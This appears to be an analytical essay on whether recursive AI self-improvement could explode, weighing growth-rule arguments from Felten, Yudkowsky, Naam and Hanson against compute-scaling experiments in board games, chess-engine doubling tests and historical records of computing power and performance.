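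Felten did not take the explosive case very seriously. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, which opened the series, he wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment, noting that population growth was once 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, so the doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but thought most people would count a rise well beyond today's rates as a singularity. His example weakens the case for ruling out an exponent above 1 from the start, though it doesn't show that AI will grow this way.

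Logarithmic rules have a problem of their own, which is clearest in an extreme version. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), calls this version the "intelligence fizzle" and presents it as a view he does not share. An AI puts w units of mental work into improving itself and gets log(w) back. It reinvests that and gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting from 1,000 units, the return is 6.908 in the first round and 6.915 in the second, and it barely changes after that.

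When Yudkowsky announced the work in *New report*, a reader asked what units mental work comes in. The choice matters a lot when returns are logarithmic. If the unit is an hour, 1,000 hours of work return 6.9 hours, less than 1% of the work put in. If the unit is a day, the same work is about 42 days and returns 3.7 days, or 9%. Power laws avoid this problem because changing the units only changes the constant in front. Felten's T log(T) is less sensitive to units than the fizzle, since they matter less as intelligence grows, but his forecast over any short period still depends on them.

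Neither growth rule is evidence about real AI research. Both take a curve from chess and replace compute with a single number called intelligence. Felten gave no measurements of design skill, and a slope from chess cannot substitute for them. Both rules also omit other things that research needs, such as chips, data and time to run experiments. A shortage of any of these could limit growth even with an exponent of 1.25. Both rules also assume that a given amount of design work adds the same amount of intelligence at every level, but it might add less as the easy ideas run out.

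### If better minds are harder to design

The novelist Ramez Naam bases a related argument on that last possibility in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, using chemistry as an analogy. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but they still struggle to model molecules. Exact calculation is feasible only for the smallest systems, and the work needed for even the fastest approximations grows with the square of the problem's size. Naam suggests that designing a mind may be similar, so that doubling its intelligence would take four times the work.

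Suppose a team with a combined intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2, which can do twice as much work as the team in the same time. The work needed to build an AI rises with the square of its intelligence, so the first AI can build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19%, the one after that is 9%, and intelligence levels off at 4, twice that of the first AI.

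(In Naam's original version, which Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes while objecting that it holds computing resources fixed, the successor was only 70% as intelligent as its designer. That is what one gets by dividing by √2 instead of multiplying.)

In a later post, Naam considered difficulty that rises with the square or cube of intelligence, or exponentially, and concluded that almost anything steeper than linear rules out a runaway. This is right for his model, but intelligence can still grow a great deal without a runaway. If difficulty rises with intelligence to the power 1.1 instead of 2, Naam's series also levels off, but at about 2,000 times the intelligence of the original team.

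The levelling-off depends on the assumption, which seems too pessimistic, that each AI in the series gets the same amount of time as the last and has to redo all the design work from the beginning. Real engineers build on what their predecessors worked out. If each AI only has to do the additional work, and difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, then intelligence grows linearly with no ceiling. In general, if difficulty rises as intelligence, I, to the power p, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I^(2 − p). This is the power rule again with 2 − p in place of a, so a runaway still requires p to be below 1.

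Naam's argument also needs a scale for intelligence, because it isn't obvious what "twice as intelligent" means. In chess, the compute needed to reach a given Elo rating rises exponentially with the rating, which would put the game among Naam's hardest problems. But if playing strength is measured by the odds of winning, the compute needed rises only as strength to the power 1/a. That power is about 1.7 when a is 0.6 and 0.8 when a is 1.25, and the second is slower than linear growth. Whether machine design is "exponentially difficult" therefore depends on the scale used.

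Naam's other evidence does not depend on a scale. Intel employs tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop has run for decades, and the doubling time has stayed roughly constant.

### When the researchers change

Yudkowsky interprets such records differently, as evidence of what happens when part of the loop improves while the people in it don't. Intel's engineers got better tools, but their brains ran at the same speed in every generation of chips.

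Yudkowsky's 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes chess in a long list of evidence about returns to mental effort. He notes that exponentially more computing power lets a fixed chess program search linearly deeper, and that this seems to bring a linear rise in Elo. The next item on his list is about algorithms. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2700. By Yudkowsky's figures, the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3202 with about a fifth as many calculations per second. Much of the rise in Felten's graph therefore came from programmers' ideas, and a graph of ratings against time cannot separate the effect of those ideas from that of faster chips.

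Other items on the list do not follow the chess pattern. Intel's research spending rose exponentially, but the power of its chips rose exponentially too, and faster. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "single Grand Growth Rule" for returns to mental effort. If he is right, the general law of equal gains per doubling fails, and we can learn little about machine design from chess unless someone can explain why the two should be alike.

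Yudkowsky also argues that a curve can change when its causes change. In his example, Moore's law, human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. This is the power rule with an exponent of 2, because faster computers are now both a product of the research and a way to speed it up. Yudkowsky claims that almost any sensible account of how people invent faster chips implies that faster inventors would invent them sooner, though he does not believe the 36-month figure itself.

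Economists call this kind of problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Governments had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and the United States accepted more inflation in the hope of lowering unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old pattern shifted because it had depended on their expectations. In the same way, Felten's straight line depended on human programmers of roughly constant ability, so it cannot show what would happen if programs took over their work.

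The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, distrusts that kind of reasoning. He argues that nobody has measured the underlying "difficulty" of inventing chips, as they can measure chip speed, and that people who forecast from a project's inner details tend to do worse than people who look up how similar projects went. Yudkowsky answers that such comparisons work well for Christmas shopping, which changes little from year to year, but badly for something new. He points out that people who compare the Singularity with past events cannot agree on which events to use. He also concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

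Yudkowsky's objection is sufficient reason not to extend Felten's line into a period when machines do the research, but it doesn't establish where the new line would go. Faster researchers would raise it, while problems that get harder as the easy ones run out would lower it. Yudkowsky expects the first effect to be stronger, but his prediction is qualitative, and he says he lacks the data for a numerical one.

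## Controlled experiments in board games

Felten's graph of chess ratings combined the effects of faster chips and better programs, and Yudkowsky lacked the data to estimate either effect. An experiment can isolate the effect of compute by running the same program with different amounts of compute and having the versions play each other. Dividing the Elo gain per doubling by 120.4 then gives the compute exponent.

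A game-playing program can use extra compute in training or in search, while it is choosing a move. Experiments on training have mostly found a constant Elo gain per doubling of compute, while experiments on search in chess have found that the gain starts large and shrinks with further doublings.

### Training compute in Hex

Hex is a two-player game on a diamond-shaped board. The players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. Jones chose Hex because enlarging the board makes the game harder without changing the rules, and he used every size from 3×3 to 9×9.

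His programs were trained with AlphaZero, a method that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017. A neural network suggests moves for a position, and a search through possible continuations improves on the suggestions. The program plays against itself using both, and the network trains on the games. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. The program starts with random moves and needs no human examples.

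Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and ran about 700 million games between them. He also matched the best networks against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they broke even with it.

For each board, Jones took the best rating that any snapshot had reached at each level of training compute. These ratings stay at the level of random play until compute passes a threshold, then rise steadily by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and flatten at perfect play. Since every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, the odds grow as compute raised to the power 500/400, or 1.25. A program with twice its opponent's training compute should therefore win about 70% of the time, slightly more than the two thirds that Jones quotes.

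He also varied the search while keeping the trained networks fixed. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search without changing the quality of play. If a fifteenfold increase in search is worth the same 500 points as a tenfold increase in training, each doubling of search adds about 128 points, which gives search an exponent of roughly 1.06.

Jones was surprised that search and training could so easily replace each other, because he had thought of search as needing much less compute. His explanation is that a search only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

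### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five, and they end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A player has at most 7 choices per turn in Connect Four and 288 in Pentago.

Each training run was repeated six times with different random starting points, and 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago were rated. In both games, among the best programs at each level of compute, the odds of winning scaled as the ratio of the two programs' compute to the power of 0.55, or about 66 Elo points per doubling. A program with twice its rival's compute therefore has an expected score of 59%. To reach odds of 10 to 1, it needs about 66 times its rival's compute, compared with about 6 times in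 Hex.

The number 0.55 has two parts. When training was long enough not to hold the programs back, playing strength grew as network size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. But a larger network also needs more training, so only part of any extra compute should go into size. The best network size for a given budget grew as compute to the power of about 0.62. Putting one power inside the other gives

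0.88 × 0.62 ≈ 0.55

which is the exponent for compute.

It isn't clear why Hex has an exponent more than twice as large. Neumann and Gros suggest that the type of game or the shape of the networks might matter, since they varied only width while Jones increased width and depth together. Draws might also explain the difference, because Connect Four and Pentago allow them and Hex does not. Three games are too few to tell which explanation is right.

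The same researchers used the same code and the same kind of network for Connect Four and Pentago, so the exponent of 0.55 may depend more on the method than on the games. But the games are quite different, so the near-identical results could also reflect a property that many games share. Neumann and Gros also converted another group's results for simulated humanoids playing football and got an exponent of roughly 0.5, though for the amount of training data instead of compute.

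### A possible cause of the straight line

The random-draw model is one explanation for why the odds of winning follow a power law in compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) tested a different explanation, based on how often each position comes up in a program's games.

Zipf's law is best known from language, where the second most common word in a long text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. In general, frequency is inversely proportional to rank raised to some power, which is close to 1 for words. Neumann and Gros found the same pattern in how often their programs reached each position in Connect Four and Pentago, with a power between about 0.8 and 1.0.

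The pattern seems to come from the way the game branches. Every game passes through the starting position, many pass through each position one move later, and hardly any share a position twenty moves later. Programs that chose moves at random produced nearly the same pattern, so it does not depend on good strategy.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of language models that connects this pattern to skill. It assumes that a model learns many separate small tasks, starting with the most common. A larger model can learn more tasks, but each new one is rarer and so reduces the average error by less. If the task frequencies follow Zipf's law, the error falls as a power of the model's size.

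AlphaZero's errors partly matched the theory's predictions. Its networks evaluated the most common positions most accurately, and their errors grew as positions became rarer. This seems odd because the most common positions come early in the game, when most of the play is still ahead and the outcome is hardest to calculate. But the errors grew gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sharp boundary between tasks a network has learned and tasks it hasn't.

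Neumann and Gros then changed how much randomness the trained programs used in choosing moves, which changes how often each position comes up. The exponent for network size changed along with these frequencies, even within a range of randomness where the programs were no worse at finding the best moves. This is decent evidence that the frequencies affect the exponent. The theory does less well at predicting its value. The theory's formula for language subtracts 1 from the Zipf power, which for these games would give zero or less instead of 0.88. The theory also predicts a straight-line relation between the Zipf power and the exponent for network size, but Neumann and Gros found a curved one.

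In two games, checkers and Oware (a game of moving seeds between pits), ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The programs hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware programs with different training settings got higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play converge on a small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common even though they have little effect on the result. The largest networks judged these positions better and the important early ones worse. Better training settings might fix this, but the results show that a program can get worse with more resources.

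### Search compute in chess engines

Chess engines choose a move by examining a tree of possible moves and replies. More compute lets them examine more positions, which programmers call nodes. Ken Thompson measured the benefit in the late 1970s by playing versions of his chess machine Belle against each other. The versions differed only in how many moves ahead they looked, counting each player's move separately.

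In one match of twenty games, a chess program looking three moves ahead scored 4 points against the same program looking four moves ahead, a gap of about 240 Elo points. Each extra move of depth took roughly 5.5 times as much work, or about two and a half doublings, so a gain of 250 points per move comes to about 100 points per doubling, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.83. In *Computer Chess Strength*, forum user jack512 traces the 100-point figure to a 1982 paper by Thompson.

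With only twenty games, luck alone could easily move the estimate for a single match by 100 points. Thompson's later matches covered more search depths, and the gain began to shrink once ratings passed about 2000.

Faster computers later allowed much larger samples. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (2013), Laskos played two copies of the engine Houdini 3 against each other, giving one twice as many nodes per move as the other. He then doubled both node counts and repeated the process, for twelve matches in all. The early matches had 5,000 games each and the last ones 1,000. The next table lists eight of the matches, with exponents calculated from his ratings.

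| Nodes per move | Elo gain | Compute exponent | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 2.5 | 16% | 11.0 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 237 | 2.0 | 23% | 7.8 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 179 | 1.5 | 33% | 5.8 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 | 1.13 | 43% | 4.7 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 134 | 1.11 | 47% | 5.4 |
| 1,024,000 against 512,000 | 115 | 0.96 | 51% | 4.8 |
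| 2,048,000 against 1,024,000 | 93 | 0.77 | 57% | 4.1 |
| 8,192,000 against 4,096,000 | 78 | 0.65 | 64% | 4.1 |

The gain falls below 120 points at the doubling from 512,000 to 1,024,000 nodes. So Houdini's odds grew faster than its compute up to about half a million nodes per move, and more slowly after that. Chance could have shifted the measured gain at that doubling by about 11 points either way, so the true gain may not fall below 120 points until one doubling later.

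The twelve gains add up to 1,998 points, which means odds of about 100,000 to 1 for 4,096 times as much compute. The average exponent is nearly 1.4, higher than in Hex. But the exponent had fallen to about a quarter of its starting value by the end, so the average is a poor guide to the next doubling.

Other engines show the same decline. In a 2016 experiment listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*, Andreas Strangmüller doubled the thinking time of the engine Komodo 9.3 eight times and played 3,000 games at each step. Increasing the time from 10 to 20 seconds per game (plus a small allowance for each move) added 144 Elo points, while increasing it from about 21 to 43 minutes added 51. The exponent fell from 1.2 to 0.42, dropping below 1 at about 40 seconds per game.

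In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke tried to estimate how well Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, would have played on the computers of earlier decades. He repeatedly halved its thinking time and played each version against the one with twice as long. The match with the longest times, 90 seconds against 45, showed a gain of only 14 Elo points, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1. That match had 100 games, so the true gain could easily be 30 points higher or lower. Hippke used 1,000 games for the later half of the matches and still found some noise, but the gain per doubling was clearly much larger at low compute.

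The Stockfish project has the largest samples. Its page *Useful data* reports an older test in which eight times as much thinking time, starting from 60 seconds per game, added 218 Elo points. That is 73 points per doubling and an exponent of 0.6. Two other matches on the page imply that the same eightfold increase adds about 393 points when starting from 10 seconds, an exponent of about 1.1.

The same page has newer matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, with about 70,000 games in each. The testers kept Stockfish 17 at a fixed thinking time and gave Stockfish 14 up to eight times as much. The improvement in Stockfish 14's results shows how much the extra time helped.

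| Starting time per game | Opening positions | Elo gain from eight times the time | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One side ahead | 183 | 0.51 |
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 123 | 0.34 |
| 60 seconds | One side ahead | 118 | 0.33 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 64 | 0.18 |

Measured by expected score, a modern chess engine is far into diminishing returns from extra thinking time even in games that last a few minutes. Increasing Stockfish 14's time eightfold from 60 seconds was not enough for it to catch up with Stockfish 17.

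A program usually gains less from extra processor threads than from a proportional increase in time. In the older tests on *Useful data*, eight threads working for 60 seconds gained 179 points over one thread, while one thread working eight times as long gained 218. The gap arises because threads duplicate some of each other's work. The testers expect this waste to shrink in longer games, but a rival who buys more chips will usually gain a little less than the exponents for time suggest.

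### How much of the flattening comes from draws

Stockfish's developers give the example of a match that ends with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner dominated, but its expected score is only 0.585, which corresponds to a lead of 60 Elo points. If the draws are excluded, its odds of winning a game are 9.5 to 1.

Draws have the same effect on the Houdini results. Between the seventh match (256,000 nodes against 128,000) and the twelfth, the Elo gain from a doubling fell from 136 points to 78, but wins per loss fell only slightly, from 4.7 to 4.1. If the twelfth match had kept its ratio of wins to losses but had only as many draws as the first, the gain would have been about 198 points. More frequent draws therefore account for a little over half of the fall from 303 points in the first match to 78 in the twelfth.

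In the Komodo matches, the side with more time won 45% of games at the first level and 19% at the last, with draws making up the difference. The side with less time won between 4% and 6% of games at every level.

Engine testers get around this by starting games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage and having the engines play each position twice, swapping sides. They can then count the pairs of games that each engine won and ignore the pairs that ended level. *Useful data* reports a measure of this kind, in which winning both games of a pair counts double. Its values convert to exponents between 1.7 and 2.2 for the Stockfish 14 matches in the table above. The exponents differ little between balanced and unbalanced openings.

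So the same games can give an exponent of 0.18 or 1.7, on opposite sides of the dividing line. The low figure is right if a draw is worth half a win. But if a draw only means that the rivals must play again until one wins, the odds depend on wins per loss, and Houdini with twice the nodes would win about four contests out of five even in the last match. Anyone who applies a chess exponent to another kind of conflict first has to decide what a draw would be in that conflict.

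Some of the decline remains when draws are excluded. Houdini still went from 11 wins per loss to 4. At shallow depths, an extra doubling lets an engine find simple tactics that its opponent misses, but fewer of these remain when both engines search deeply.

### The rating of perfect play

Most experts believe chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, programs that hardly ever err will draw nearly all their games with each other, and extra compute will not help. Stockfish's developers report that top engines already draw close to 100% of their games from balanced openings, at least with ample time and fast hardware.

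Felten's post for Princeton CITP gives a simple argument that Elo ratings have a ceiling. Suppose a program chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and each side makes fifty moves per game. The program then makes one mistake every two games on average, so Felten reckoned that it plays about half its games without a mistake. In those games it does as well as a perfect player would, so it scores 50% on average against one. Even if it loses all its other games, it scores at least 25% overall, which means a perfect player can be rated no more than about 200 points higher.

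If each move independently has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of fifty good moves in a row is 0.99^50, or about 61%. This slightly lowers the upper bound on the gap, to about 145 Elo points.

For an estimate of the ceiling itself, Felten relied on Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies chess players' errors. Regan uses an engine to measure how much each move worsens the player's position. Average error falls in a nearly straight line as ratings rise, so one can extend the line to the point where the error is zero. One version of it was

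rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

where the error is in pawns per move. Perfect play would then have a rating of 3571. Felten rounded this kind of estimate to 3600 and put AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, which left little room for further progress.

After AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, several people asked Regan whether his estimate still held. He defended it in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) with an argument much like Felten's. He supposed that a top engine of the day, with a little randomness added so that opponents couldn't prepare for it, would score 10% to 15% against any player. He rated those engines at about 3200, which put the limit between 3500 and 3600. He said that a player scoring more than 90% against such an engine would prove him wrong.

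Ratings have since gone well past 3600. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines, rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 on one of its lists. That rating isn't directly comparable with 3600, because the list is for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, and each list has its own zero point. In 2017, ratings for the same engines differed by about 200 points between the two main lists. Stockfish's developers think it is now almost impossible to place the engine on the human scale, since a human would have to play it long enough to get a few wins and draws.

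Direct matches are a better test. In a tournament of Stockfish versions on *Useful data*, Stockfish 15 finished about 468 points above Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat, even from balanced openings. That lead implies an expected score of 94%, which is above Regan's threshold. But the engines had only five seconds per game, and Regan's claim was about engines with hours to think. Stockfish 8 was evidently far from perfect at that speed, though it may have been close to perfect with hours per game.

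Regan has since raised his own estimate, giving a range of 3500 to 4000 in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He argues that if Stockfish 17 can score at least 25% against any opponent, no player can be more than 200 points above it. Such a limit rises whenever the best engine improves, so it only weakly constrains how good engines will get.

According to the notes, the line from average errors can't settle the question, because the engine that checks the moves is itself rated about 3100 to 3200 and can't reliably tell a mistake from a good move that it misjudges. On recent data, the straight line reaches zero error at 3193, a rating that engines already exceed. On Regan's other measure, how often a player picks the engine's first choice, agreement would reach 100% at a rating above 5000. Strong engines agree with each other only about 75% of the time.

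Laskos tried to find the ceiling from the doubling experiments instead. He fitted a curve to Houdini's shrinking gains, added up the gains from all further doublings, and estimated a rating of 4870 for a perfect engine. He also published a simpler formula, in which a doubling adds about 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the number of nodes. Another forum member added up the gains from that formula and got a ceiling between 4540 and 4600. Both curves fit the measurements well, but their ceilings differ by about 300 points.

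A later discussion, *Doubling of time control*, includes Laskos's forecast that doublings would stop helping Komodo at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, because every game against itself would be a draw. By 2020 Stockfish 12 was rated about 3700 and still lost occasionally. Laskos withdrew his general statements about ceilings and gains per doubling, since both depend on the openings, the opponents and the method for converting draws into ratings.

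He had come to doubt that perfect play has a single rating. A program with a complete table of correct moves never loses a drawn position, but it might choose moves that are easy to answer and so draw with much weaker opponents. Its rating could then be lower than that of an imperfect engine that sets traps. A perfect player that also set traps might beat every imperfect opponent, and its rating would then have no limit. Peter Gerdes made a similar objection in the comments on *Truth From Zero?*. The objection also applies to Felten's argument, because an opponent who steers the game towards difficult positions will raise the program's error rate above its 1% in ordinary games.

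The ceiling is real in the sense that a top engine now gains very few points from extra compute when it starts from a balanced opening and has plenty of time. The specific figure of 3600 has little support left.

### Larger boards and other tasks

Chess may leave less room than other games for programs to outrate the best humans. According to *Truth From Zero?*, DeepMind's programs were more than 1,500 points above the best humans in Go and in shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but less than 700 above them in chess. Regan attributes the difference to draws.

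Hex allows a cleaner comparison because only the size of the board changes. Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo points each time the board gets one row and one column larger. In his fitted curves, however, the rating of random play falls by only 270 points per step while perfect play stays at zero, which would make the gap on the 9×9 board about 1,860 points. By either figure, the gap grows steadily with board size, and it is a property of the game because it doesn't depend on who is playing.

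At about 150 Elo points per doubling of compute, the fitted curves leave room for fewer than two useful doublings on the 3×3 board and about twelve on the 9×9 board. Each step up in board size also takes seven times as much compute to reach perfect play. A curve that flattens on a small board may therefore reflect the limit of that game rather than a limit on the returns to skill, and it can't be used to predict how far the gains continue on a larger board.

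Jones could predict results on large boards quite accurately from results on small ones. This is encouraging for forecasting large systems from small experiments, but every board had the same rules. Neumann and Gros extrapolated further, from Connect Four and Pentago to AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained with vastly more compute. DeepMind's networks were far smaller than the best size predicted by the trend from Connect Four and Pentago. DeepMind may have made them too small, or the trend may not hold for harder games.

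Tasks outside games differ from board games in ways that a larger board does not capture. One reader of Felten's post for Princeton CITP objected to comparing board games with management or picking stocks. In chess and Go, nothing is hidden, moves have certain effects, and the winner is clear. These features also make AlphaZero's training possible. It can generate as many practice games as its compute allows, and the rules determine the correct result of each one without outside testing. A program that designs drugs has to wait for laboratory tests, so doubling its compute does not double the number of results it can learn from.

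Most opponents in these experiments are also copies or close relatives of the same program, with the same blind spots. Engine programmers have long suspected that matches between such similar programs exaggerate the benefit of extra compute. A different kind of opponent might have weaknesses that take little compute to exploit, or strengths that more compute can't overcome.

Jones also wondered whether ratings would jump suddenly at some level of compute, as they might if a program learned a key idea. He found no jumps on any board, but said this could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

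## Historical records of computing power and performance

Few people have run controlled experiments like these outside games. For work such as weather forecasting or oil drilling, the evidence is usually a record of how much computing power people had over the years and how well they did with it. Thompson and colleagues assembled five such records, for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They concluded that exponential growth in compute had produced only linear improvement in all five.

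### The five records

The chess record runs from a 1957 program by Alex Bernstein to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Until 2006 the results come from games against humans, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship. Compute here means the number of positions a program examines per second. For Go, usable compute figures start in 1990, and the researchers inferred each program's rating from its opponent's rank and any handicap.

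The weather record covers forecasts by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American weather agency. Its supercomputers divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how conditions in each box affect neighbouring boxes. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times as much compute. Between 1972 and 2017, NOAA's average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit.

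A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape. In a regular contest, programs predict these shapes and are scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their predictions match the shapes found in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues read roughly 200 papers from the contest but could work out the compute for only five programs.

Oil companies send shock waves into the ground and use computers to reconstruct the rock layers from the echoes. The plan was to study four companies, but two had too few data points and Chevron's figures looked unreliable, leaving only BP. Performance is measured by the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, with a downward trend removed because drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out.

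In each field, the researchers fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. "Variation explained" in the table is the share of the differences in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Measure | Change per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 49% | 104 |
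| Weather, 3 days ahead | Error in °F | −0.33 | 94% | 22 |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | Error in °F | −0.30 | 73% | 18 |
| Protein folding | Score out of 100 | +6.7 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Successful wells | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The chess figure is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that the builders of Deep Blue assumed when they planned their hardware.

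Thompson and colleagues expect that progress would slow in many fields if chips stopped getting cheaper, because few people would pay for the compute needed to sustain it. Compute in the fields they studied grew by between 38% and 145% a year, and falling chip prices made much of that growth affordable. Without further price falls, ten times the compute would cost ten times as much. NOAA's compute has grown by about 50% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years, so keeping up the old rate of progress would mean multiplying its computing budget by ten in that time to make temperature forecasts a third of a degree more accurate.

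### What "linear" means in each field

In chess, a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute is 73 points per doubling, which gives a compute exponent of 0.6. The result for Go is almost the same. A constant Elo gain per doubling is a power law in the odds of winning, so the results for both games fit the usual assumption in economics that output follows a power law in its inputs, although Thompson and colleagues contrast their finding with that assumption.

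They also fit power laws, but for the games they used the logarithm of the Elo rating and got an exponent of 0.05. The exponent means very little because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to roughly 0.035.

The sceptical reading is better supported in weather forecasting, because a degree of error is a physical amount that doesn't depend on any rival. To convert a third of a degree into a probability of beating another forecaster, one would need to know how both forecasters' errors vary from day to day.

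Even here, the data don't establish that the line is straight. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the three-day error by about 8%, explains 92% of the variation, against 94% for the straight line. Despite fitting past data almost equally well, the two curves give very different projections. Halving the 2017 error would take NOAA about 35,000 times as much compute under the straight line and about 300 million times as much under the power law. The straight line also implies that forecasts would become perfect after nine more tenfold increases, which can't be right because the atmosphere is chaotic.

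The other two measures have upper limits. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein program, scored around 90 out of 100, so two more steps of 6.7 points would take it past the maximum. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that should have raised its success rate by about 228 points, while the background trend that the researchers removed, a fall of 14 points a year, should have lowered it by about 290. A success rate cannot change by more than 100 points. The figure of 43 points depends heavily on how one separates these opposing trends, so it would be unwise to apply it to any other company or period.

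### What a correlation can and cannot show

NOAA's compute grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of its compute. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellites and the methods for solving the equations, would therefore fit the fall in forecast errors about as well. The 94% in the table is an upper limit on the share creditable to faster chips, and the true share might be far lower.

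Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that two rising trends can correlate by accident, but they give several reasons to think that computing power does improve performance. Engineers in these fields run tests that isolate the effect of compute. NOAA, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves before asking for a bigger computer. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they would hardly have done if the machines made no difference.

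This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the past improvement came from compute. The most relevant check on that is in the paper's appendix, which compares changes from one data point to the next instead of overall levels. If compute drives performance, larger jumps in compute should go with larger jumps in performance.

The results are much weaker. In Go the slope falls only slightly, from 246 to 209 points, but changes in compute explain just 24% of the changes in rating. BP's figure falls from 43 percentage points to 22. The three-day weather slope drops by about a third, and the effect for forecasts four to seven days ahead is not distinguishable from zero. The protein slope holds up, but it is based on only four changes. In chess the slope falls to 93 points, and changes in compute explain 3% of the variation. The typical error in the chess regression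 is almost 1,800 Elo points, so its estimate of the slope is very imprecise.

Thompson and colleagues point out that this is a demanding test, because programmers may need years to take full advantage of a new machine. That is a fair defence, but it also means the original slopes include the effect of the software people wrote in those years. They acknowledge this by crediting the gains to both computing power and the algorithms needed to use it.

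AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the top program on a Swedish rating list year by year. It finds a very regular climb, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. That jump is hard to attribute because the list had introduced new test hardware and the software had also improved.

### Old engines on new computers, and new engines on old ones

Chess allows a better test, because old programs still run. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tested Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. He ran it on a modern server with about 200 times the compute per move. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. From these results, he estimated that the new hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. He also tested Stockfish 3, from 2013, which gained 189 points from eight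 times the compute.

The next table compares these gains with the historical slope. Its last row comes from an experiment by Hippke with Stockfish 8.

| What changed | Compute ratio | Elo gain | Gain per doubling | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software, 1957–2019 | 10 | 242 | 73 | 0.60 |
| Hardware only, Rebel 6 | about 200 | 274 | 36 | 0.30 |
| Hardware only, Stockfish 3 | 8 | 189 | 63 | 0.52 |
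| Hardware only, Stockfish 8 | about 1,500 | 550 | 52 | 0.43 |

All three engines gained less per doubling than the historical record suggests, as one would expect if better software produced part of the historical gain. The estimates are rough, and Rebel's could be off by 60 points or more. In the doubling experiments, Houdini 3's average gain per doubling was more than twice the historical figure, but it started from very low compute and played only copies of itself, which tends to exaggerate differences. Hippke notes that Stockfish 13 led Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, but by only 379 on a list that compares many different engines.

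The long-run record looks straight because programmers kept replacing engines whose gains from extra compute were shrinking. The historical slope therefore doesn't measure how much any particular engine gained from faster hardware. A company that bought faster chips but kept its old software would have fallen below the trend.

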